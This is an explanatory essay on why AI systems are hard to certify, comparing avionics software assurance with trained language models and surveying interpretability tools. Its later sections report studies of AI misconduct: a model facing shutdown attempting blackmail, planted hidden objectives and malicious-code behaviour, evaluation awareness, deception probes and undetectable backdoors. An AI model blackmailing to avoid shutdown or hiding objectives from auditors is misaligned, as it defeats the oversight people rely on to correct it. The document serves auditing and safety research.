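# Why AI systems are hard to certify as safe

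## What certification requires, and how a trained model differs from ordinary software

Certification is a formal statement by a named party that a product meets a stated requirement. Aviation authorities certify aircraft and the software inside them, and engineers in rail and nuclear power have long had to make a similar case that their systems are acceptably safe. Governments and developers now want comparable statements about what an AI system cannot or will not do, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Such statements are much harder to support for a trained neural network than for ordinary software, mostly because people produce the two in different ways.

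A usable certificate has four parts: the version examined, a requirement, evidence that the version meets it, and conditions of use. The version must be identified exactly enough that anyone can tell whether their copy is the one that was examined. The requirement must be measurable, such as "sounds the alarm within two seconds", because "safe" is too vague to check. The conditions of use matter because an engine controller that is fit for one aircraft may be unfit for another. In *Explicate ’78*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind aviation's software standard. They attached a description of the software's intended function and the regulations that define acceptable safety to its main conclusion, and they note that limits on the operating environment belong there too.

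### How airborne software wins approval

The standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position for Europe and adds that anyone who uses another method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

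How much work a developer has to do depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The levels range from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, which has no objectives for the developer to meet.

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it drops below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers start from that system requirement and write high-level software requirements, such as that the program must raise a warning when both conditions hold. From these they derive low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, which specify the sensors to read, how often to read them and what to do when two altimeters disagree. Programmers write the source code, perhaps a few dozen lines, only after this is done. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how developers at Level A must trace every system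 requirement down to code and test cases, and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works perfectly.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Say the warning depends on a line that checks whether the gear is up *and* the altitude is below 500 feet. Statement coverage, the measure for Level C, needs only enough tests to run every statement, so one test that triggers the warning may do. Decision coverage, which Level B adds, needs a second test in which the check comes out false. At Level A developers must also reach modified condition/decision coverage, meaning that each condition has to change the outcome on its own. Here that takes three tests:

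- gear up and low, which triggers the warning
- gear down and low, which does not
- gear up and high, which does not

The exercise checks the tests as much as the program. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), it either confirms that the requirements-based tests are adequate or produces data that lead engineers to refine them. Unexercised code may also be "dead" code, left over from an error or a change of plan, that no input can reach. Developers must deal with that too, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*.

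The developers then freeze the result by labelling every version of every item, keeping baselines to trace changes against, and controlling which versions anyone may load onto an aircraft. They also control the compiler version because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, two versions may turn the same source into slightly different machine code. The FAA wants software that operators load in the field to have a part number that someone can verify once the program is in the equipment. Anyone who later modifies approved software has to analyse the impact of the change and decide what to verify again.

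None of this proves that the software is safe. Holloway and Graydon found that the argument depends heavily on a separate safety process and on system requirements set outside the standard. If the 500-foot figure is wrong, perfect code will still use the wrong figure. They also found that in many places neither the standard nor its companion document explains why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. The process does let an examiner pick any line of an approved Level A program and find out why it is there, which tests ran it and who checked those tests.

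### How developers make a language model

Building a language model starts with a very large body of text, which software cuts into short pieces called tokens. Engineers then write code that defines a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which start out essentially random.

During training, the code shows the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. It then computes a penalty, which in the usual set-up is

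−log p(actual next token | the tokens before it),

so that a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and the code nudges all the weights that way. It repeats this over the whole body of text. Nobody chooses the value of any single weight, and nothing in the penalty mentions chemistry, translation or computer security. Whatever the finished model can do in those fields, it can do because that helped to predict text.

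Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of helpful answers and of refusals. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards some outputs over others. Both steps change the same weights. Finally, engineers build a harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. They often add a filter that blocks some inputs or outputs. A model that can use tools over many steps is called an agent.

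Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, whereas conventional engineers define them beforehand.

Some steps in DO-178C carry over to chatbots. A developer can write system requirements for one and can freeze its model, because the weights are a file that can be labeled and checked against a copy. However, a developer who builds on another company's model may have no say over when that file changes. The harness is ordinary code and can go through the ordinary process.

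A trained model lacks the middle of this chain because there are no low-level requirements for its weights to implement. In its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee on machine learning in aviation states that humans cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model, and that its low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs. Tracing backwards from the weights to requirements also fails. If code without a requirement counts as a finding, every weight in the model would count as one too.

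Code coverage also means little for a language model. The code that runs the model has few branches, so a single prompt, even "hello", executes nearly all of it. A tester could report close to full statement coverage after one prompt and have learned almost nothing, because whether an answer is harmless or dangerous depends on the weights and the input.

Tracing a model to a requirement seems a bigger problem than randomness, on which Zietsman puts much of the blame. A model that samples its words can answer the same question differently twice. Developers can largely switch sampling off so that the model gives the same answer every time, but this makes it no easier to trace to a requirement.

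The aviation committee's draft standard, as described in its 2025 slides, covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning once in service, and only up to Level C. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but Zietsman, writing that month, gives December 2026 as the target. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance only up to Level C and only for selected uses. One of these is recognising runway signs, a much narrower task than those a general-purpose language model handles. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments in September 2026.

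### Cannot, will not, and prevented from

When an AI system declines to write a program that breaks into a company's server, the model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but decline because of its fine-tuning, or a filter may have stopped the request before the model received it. These cases can look identical from the outside, but they correspond to three different safety claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

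"The model cannot do X" states a capability limit. A capability is what a model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to do it, so the evidence for a limit has to be a record of competent effort that failed. For the break-in program, this effort, called elicitation, means skilled people trying varied prompts, good tools, a well-built harness and some further training on similar tasks. The claim also needs a stated ceiling on the effort, because a model can probably acquire almost any skill with enough extra training, and without a ceiling the claim would almost always be false. Lee and colleagues use a claim of this form as their example of what a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, might set out to establish. This kind of claim is attractive because it does not depend on safeguards. If thieves copy the weights and remove the filter, the model still cannot do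 X within the stated effort.

"The model will not do X" is a claim about behaviour, and it can be true even if the model is able to do X. The evidence must cover the inputs the model will receive in use, including those from people trying hard to get round the refusal, and it must give some reason to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs. For example, a test in which the model refuses a thousand polite requests only supports a claim about polite requests. The claim also assumes that the weights stay the same, since someone who can retrain the model may be able to train the refusal away.

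"The system around it prevents X" can hold even if the model is able to help with X and would help if asked. The examiner needs evidence about the filter, the permissions and the monitoring, and evidence that there is no way around them, such as stealing a copy of the weights. Parts of this case can look like conventional engineering. For example, a rule that denies an agent any network connection is a few lines of code that can be traced to a requirement and tested. A filter that is itself a trained model cannot be traced to a requirement in this way, so certifying it raises the same difficulties as certifying the model it guards.

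### What an examiner can get access to

How much of this evidence anyone can gather depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, examiners can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and internal activity, run experiments on both, and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is in between. For example, a developer might reveal the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment: training data, methods, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

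| What the examiner wants to do | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail | No | Yes | No |
| Study or interfere with internal activity | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Examine training data, methods and source code | No | No | Yes |

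(Gradients are the same calculus that drives training, turned on the input: they indicate which small changes would push the model towards a chosen output.)

The last row is easy to overlook. Someone who has all of a model's weights still does not have its training data, so full access to the model does not replace the developer's records.

The three claims require different kinds of access. Seriously testing the claim that a model "cannot" do something includes fine-tuning it, which an examiner with only black-box access cannot do. The claim that a system "prevents" something requires separate tests of the filter and the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not reveal which parts a system has. For "will not", they note that a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Their example is an auditor who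 worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering, but access to the model's internal activity would let them check whether it distinguishes users who said they were conservative from users who said they were liberal. If no classifier could use that activity to tell the two groups apart, that would be considerably stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

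Developers reasonably worry about giving outsiders access to a model's weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues suggest what they call de facto white-box access, in which examiners can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot take the weights away. They admit that nobody has fully worked out how to build such an interface. They argue that deeper access permits stronger tests than black-box access does. They do not claim that it would be enough, and they describe the thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge.

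Language models are hard to certify for three reasons. Nobody can tell what a model is able to do just by reading its code or weights. Developers retrain it, which can quickly change its abilities. It can also produce outputs that nobody expected, which makes limits on its outputs hard to define and enforce.

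## Why the code and the raw weights do not show what a model can do

An engineer can usually find out what an unfamiliar program does by reading it. The program that runs a language model is also readable, and shorter than many people expect, but it only specifies the order of the arithmetic. The results depend on billions of weights, which the program loads from a separate file.

### From a prompt to the next word

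Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The code splits the text into tokens, here perhaps one per word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. It uses that number to look up a row in a large table of weights. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, and in a large model it may have thousands of entries. The code also accounts for each token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

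Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information from one token to another. The code multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "is", it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and blends the values in those proportions. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, write the step as

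Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ / √d_k) v

where d_k is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training has produced suitable weights, "France" gets a large share here, and the vector for "is" picks up information about France.

The code then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by another table of weights, adds a constant to each result, replaces negative numbers with zero (many recent models use a smoother rule) and multiplies by one more table. Engineers call this step the MLP, for multilayer perceptron, and each intermediate number is the output of one "neuron". Attention and the MLP make up a layer. A large model has dozens of layers, which all run the same code with different weights.

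After the last layer, the code multiplies the final token's vector by an output table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. "Paris" might get 0.9. The code picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. Without the housekeeping, the program for one pass looks roughly like this:

```
x = embedding[tokens] + position
for layer in layers:
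    x = x + attention(x, layer.weights)
    x = x + mlp(x, layer.weights)
probabilities = softmax(last(x) * output_weights)
```

The code has no line about France or capitals. Searching it for nerve agents would also find nothing, whether or not the model could help someone make one.

### One program, different abilities

A single neuron is enough to show why the code and the raw weights do not reveal what a model can do. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, x1 + x2 + b), where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 and training sets the number b.

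| x1 | x2 | Result with b = −1 | Result with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With b = −1, the result is positive only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes AND. With b = 0, it is positive when either input is 1, so the neuron computes OR. Suppose x1 means that an aircraft's landing gear is up, x2 means that the aircraft is below 500 feet, and a positive result sounds a warning. The same line of code gives the crew the warning they need when b = −1, but sounds it throughout the cruise and on every normal landing when b = 0.

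The same thing happens with whole networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the kind described above to do addition modulo 113, in which the count goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

Early in training, a network learning to add pairs of numbers got its training pairs right but did badly on others, because it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never trained on rose to nearly 100%. The code, the number of layers and the number of weights stayed the same throughout. An examiner given this information about an early version and a late version, but not the values of their weights, could not have told which one could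 add.

### Why running every line tests so little

One prompt runs nearly all of a language model's code, and the same is largely true of other kinds of neural network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) studied networks for jobs such as steering cars and detecting malware. For most of the systems tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code, counting a neuron as covered once some test pushes its output above a chosen threshold.

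Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary tests miss unusual combinations of features. A network that sorts pictures into faces and cars might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A clown's red nose would activate both, but few test sets contain clowns, so testers may never find out if the network classifies them as cars. Pei and colleagues built a tool that searched for inputs that activated more neurons and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a steering network turned the right way on one image but into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

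Neuron coverage has been a weak guide for testing language models. Ren and colleagues tried seven coverage measures on five models from older families such as BERT and GPT-2. If a measure exposes errors well, inputs designed to cause errors should raise coverage far more than inputs with random noise added. The difference was only 0.32%. Most of the gain in coverage seemed to come from the inputs being new, whether or not they caused errors. The measures worked better for identifying varied sets of tests, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups by one definition of variety and 30 of 33 by another.

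The AND/OR neuron suggests why tests miss errors. The input (1, 1) gives a positive result in both versions, so a tester who runs only that input gets full code coverage and full neuron coverage without learning whether the neuron computes AND or OR. A test with one input at 0 would settle it, but a tester would think of that test only if someone had written down what the neuron was for.

### What inspection does reveal

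The code and the developer's records are still worth having. From them an examiner can learn:

- the architecture and size of the model, such as the number of layers and weights and how much text it can process at once
- the training procedure, including the data, the settings and what the developer rewarded
- the tools the harness connects to the model, and the permissions that come with them
- the filters in place, and what happens when one of them fails

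An examiner can settle some safety questions, such as whether the model has any way to send email, by checking its tools and permissions. Training records are more useful for deciding where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues mention audits that found hateful and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets. They also note that fine-tuning a model takes carefully chosen settings, which a developer may have spent weeks or months finding, so an examiner who gets those settings can run better tests sooner.

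None of this lists the model's abilities. A training set full of virology papers is a good reason to test a model on virology, but it doesn't show how much virology the model can do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the EU's AI Act, arguing that even full disclosure of training data, architecture and evaluation methods would not explain the model's behaviour.

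Developers have used the limits of source code as an argument against handing it over. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google told the EU that "there will always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They liken auditing by inputs and outputs alone to judging software without reading or modifying its source. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

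Google was partly right. Running a model can show how well it translates or writes malware, and reading the short loop above cannot. But "always" is too strong. Suppose a filter skips its checks for certain customer accounts. That exception might be one line of code that any reader would notice, while an auditor without such an account could send prompts for months and never see its effect. Google's comparison also leaves out the weights, and an examiner need not choose between reading code and running tests.

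EU law has since moved towards wider access. The AI Act itself names source code but not weights, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, notes in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute welcomed a draft that added weights and hosting infrastructure, arguing that some serious risks do not show up when examiners can only send queries. But DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, had asked the EU to remove provisions on source code access. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists source code and model weights as separate items that the European Commission may request.

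### Reading the weights of a network that adds

An examiner who gets the weights has a complete description of the model's arithmetic, in numbers without labels. Stanovsky and colleagues write a simplified network, without attention, as one formula:

O = φ(… φ(φ(X · W₁) · W₂) … · W_k)

In the formula for a neural network, X is the input, O is the output, each W is a table of weights, and φ is a simple function such as max(0, ·). Car crash tests rely on the formula force = mass × acceleration, and engineers know what mass and acceleration stand for before they measure anything. But no engineer decides what an entry in W₁ stands for, and after training it may not correspond to anything with a name.

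Researchers can work out what the weights do in small networks, as Nanda and colleagues did for their adding network. It has one layer, vectors of 128 numbers and 512 neurons, and six equations describe all its arithmetic. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 weights. A language model with 100 billion weights would be more than 400,000 times as large.

They found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. The steps are:

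1. The embedding table turns each number a into a point on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn, and adding 113 brings it back to where it began.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. They do it with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching rule for sines.
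3. For every possible answer c, the output table computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for all the others.
4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The sum 100 + 20 shows why the model needs several circles. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer, 7, scores 1, but the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The two answers are eight steps apart, and each step is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make almost one full turn. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

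Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network, so the researchers had to find it. They began by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of numbers into waves, to the embedding table. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the table of weights connecting the neurons to the output, leaving a remainder of under 0.55% of its size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

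Patterns like these could be a coincidence or a side effect of something else, so Nanda and colleagues interfered with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs made it clearly worse. Keeping only those five improved it, reducing the training penalty by 70%. When they blocked the ten patterns between the neurons and the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. This is about as good as evidence of this kind gets, although 79 neurons did not fit the formula well.

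Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much earlier saved versions of the network relied on them. The adding mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the results on unseen pairs stayed poor, so an examiner with only those results would have had no warning that accuracy would jump. But the measurement depended on frequencies found in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

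They also had two large advantages over anyone who examines a language model. They knew the network did addition, and they could check their explanation against every possible input. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they expect larger models to use more and bigger mechanisms for harder tasks.

Knowing what task a network was trained on is not always enough to work out how it does it. Researchers who looked at similar networks trained on multiplication found every frequency mixed together, which suggested a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixing to the use of the usual Fourier transform, which suits addition. A version suited to multiplication shows that the same kind of network converts the multiplication into an addition and then adds. A certifier who finds no recognisable mechanism for a dangerous ability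 may therefore have used the wrong mathematics to look for it.

An explanation of one network may not hold for the next one either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which networks trained on the same additions learned a different method from the "clock" method above, nicknamed "pizza". In that work, one network could also contain several methods in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changes in the training settings were enough to produce different mechanisms. An examiner would have to check each new set of weights, even if the task and the code had not changed.

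In all these cases, the difficulty arose even though nobody was trying to hide anything. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant behaviour that no feasible computation can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof covers some training methods and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

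## How far interpretability can read a model's computation

Nobody has explained a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained their small adding network. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation, mostly work on a narrower problem. They record the vectors that pass between a model's layers while it handles a prompt, and look for directions in those vectors, called features, that stand for something recognisable, such as "this text is French" or "this code has a bug". A certifier needs to know how much of a model these methods cover, and whether finding no sign of something dangerous is enough to conclude that it is absent.

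### More features than dimensions

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so we can't simply label each neuron with the one thing it responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the standard explanation, which is that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

The smallest case has two neurons and three features. Draw each feature as an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

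A = (1, 0)  B = (−1/2, √3/2)  C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and cos 120° = −0.5. Activating A alone therefore gives a reading of 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others.

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
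|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, as the MLP does, the readings for A alone become 1, 0 and 0, so the network has fitted a third feature into two dimensions without error when only one feature is active. When two are active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activity is the same as when none are.

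Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together, as is true of most things a language model has to represent. Larger models also have far more dimensions, which reduces the overlap between features. In 4,096 dimensions, two arrows that point in random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. Such a model can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference, and nobody has a list of them. Watching single neurons won't produce one, because different features can give a neuron the same value. In the triangle, the first neuron's value is −0.5 for both B and C.

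### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the cheapest way to look for one feature. The examiner collects examples with known answers, such as honest and deceptive responses, records the model's activity h on each, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for one group and low for the other. The output is one number about one concept, which the examiner had to choose in advance.

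Probes have produced some of the best results in the field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one to detect strategic deception. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that it separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

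A 1% false-alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The probe may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a model does not deceive.

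Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the model they are studying. It turns the activity h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

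The first term is the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version, so it penalises anything the features leave out. The second term adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the network to rebuild each vector from as few features as it can. The number λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one candidate feature, and a person or another model labels it by reading the texts that activate it most.

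The second term also shrinks the measured strength of features and can remove weak ones entirely, which matters for safety. For a single feature with an arrow of length 1 and a true strength of s, the strength a that minimises (s − a)² + λa is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 disappears. Newer designs reduce the shrinkage, but they all have to limit how many features can be active, and weak features tend to be the ones left out.

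The rebuilt activity is also only approximate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team then made further work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Seth and Sankarapu cite later papers in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, in one case random ones, and in which attempts to steer a model with their features proved fragile. One of these, by Ronge and colleagues (2026), has a title about a "coffee" feature that activates on coffins. DeepMind's researchers have since moved away from reverse-engineering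 whole networks and towards what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which they judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task.

These results weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders as detectors more than the case for using them as search tools. A probe does better when the examiner has labelled examples of the problem. An examiner who does not know what is wrong with a model has nothing to train a probe on, so a sparse autoencoder's long, noisy list of candidate features may be a reasonable place to start.

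### Patching and attribution graphs

A probe may pick up information that a model encodes but never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The examiner runs the model on two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies the activity at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that location carried information about the country. Repeating this across the network shows how much each location affects the answer, but only for the contrast the examiner chose.

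Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version of this experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They swapped a single concept and left the rest of the model's activity alone. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer it, a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

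The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions. It produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a harder test, a single swap had to work across several questions about the same thing. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers for the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been barely visible before the swap. The model may have been computing those answers some other way, or the researchers may have had the wrong direction for the concept. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

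Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace how a model's features combine to produce an answer. They replace parts of the model with features from a trained dictionary, much like a sparse autoencoder's, calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones, and prune the weak links. The resulting diagram shows the route from prompt to answer, but it covers only one prompt and has the same gaps as the dictionary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the impressive examples they published come from that quarter.

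### Audits that found something

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of whether these tools help an auditor. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate outputs during fine-tuning. These programs supposedly had odd biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and the model exploited those biases without disclosing it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not.

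The game, which Seth and Sankarapu treat as the positive case for interpretability, is good evidence that deep access helps auditors, but much weaker evidence of how much a team could have found using interpretability alone. The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and searching the training data was one of the methods that worked.

Gurnee and colleagues tried their method on the same kind of planted objective, and on ordinary models too. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks what a piece of internal activity would tend to make the model say, either immediately or later on. It works as follows:

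1. For a given layer, compute how a tiny change in the activity there would change the activity at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. This table of effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the table over a thousand varied prompts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them:

   J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

3. Multiply the activity from a new prompt by J, and then by the model's own output table, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
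4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

The lens outputs a short list of words at each layer and each position in the text. *A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic's summary of 6 July 2026, compares the activity the lens picks out with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "survival" and "threatening". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to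 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180. An examiner who read only the original transcripts would have seen no blackmail attempts.

In an audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. The lens also helped explain this behavior, listing "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the fabricated results. For two models with planted faults, it listed "reward" and "bias" in the one that had learned to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one that wrote malicious code.

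Anthropic's staff were studying their own company's models, so an outside check is valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, provided one in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He and two junior researchers reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. For two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test did not isolate a hidden step of reasoning on that model.

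Nanda was also cautious about the blackmail result. Removing the directions for "fake" and "test" makes a model less likely to write those words, and writing "this is a test" affects what it does next. So the behaviour might have changed partly because the model did not write those words, rather than because it no longer recognised the test. He still expects some of the effect to be real. The prompt injection case impressed him more because he would not have thought of its explanation himself.

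He thinks the lens is good for coming up with hypotheses but less good for confirming them. He expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything important. He also considers sparse autoencoders useful but limited and flawed.

### Why finding nothing proves little

An examiner who finds a feature and shows by patching that the model uses it has solid evidence that the feature is present, even without understanding the rest of the model. A claim that something is absent requires evidence about the rest of the model too.

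Language models can track the number of characters in a line of text, which they need to do to break lines in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were. In one passage the model answered 46, and after the researchers applied a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties, it answered 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines when it was only continuing the text.

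An examiner using the lens to look for counting while the model wrote would have found none, even though the model was counting. This mistake was easy to discover because anyone can see where the lines end, but few people would look for the output that reveals a hidden objective. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass the activity their lens can read.

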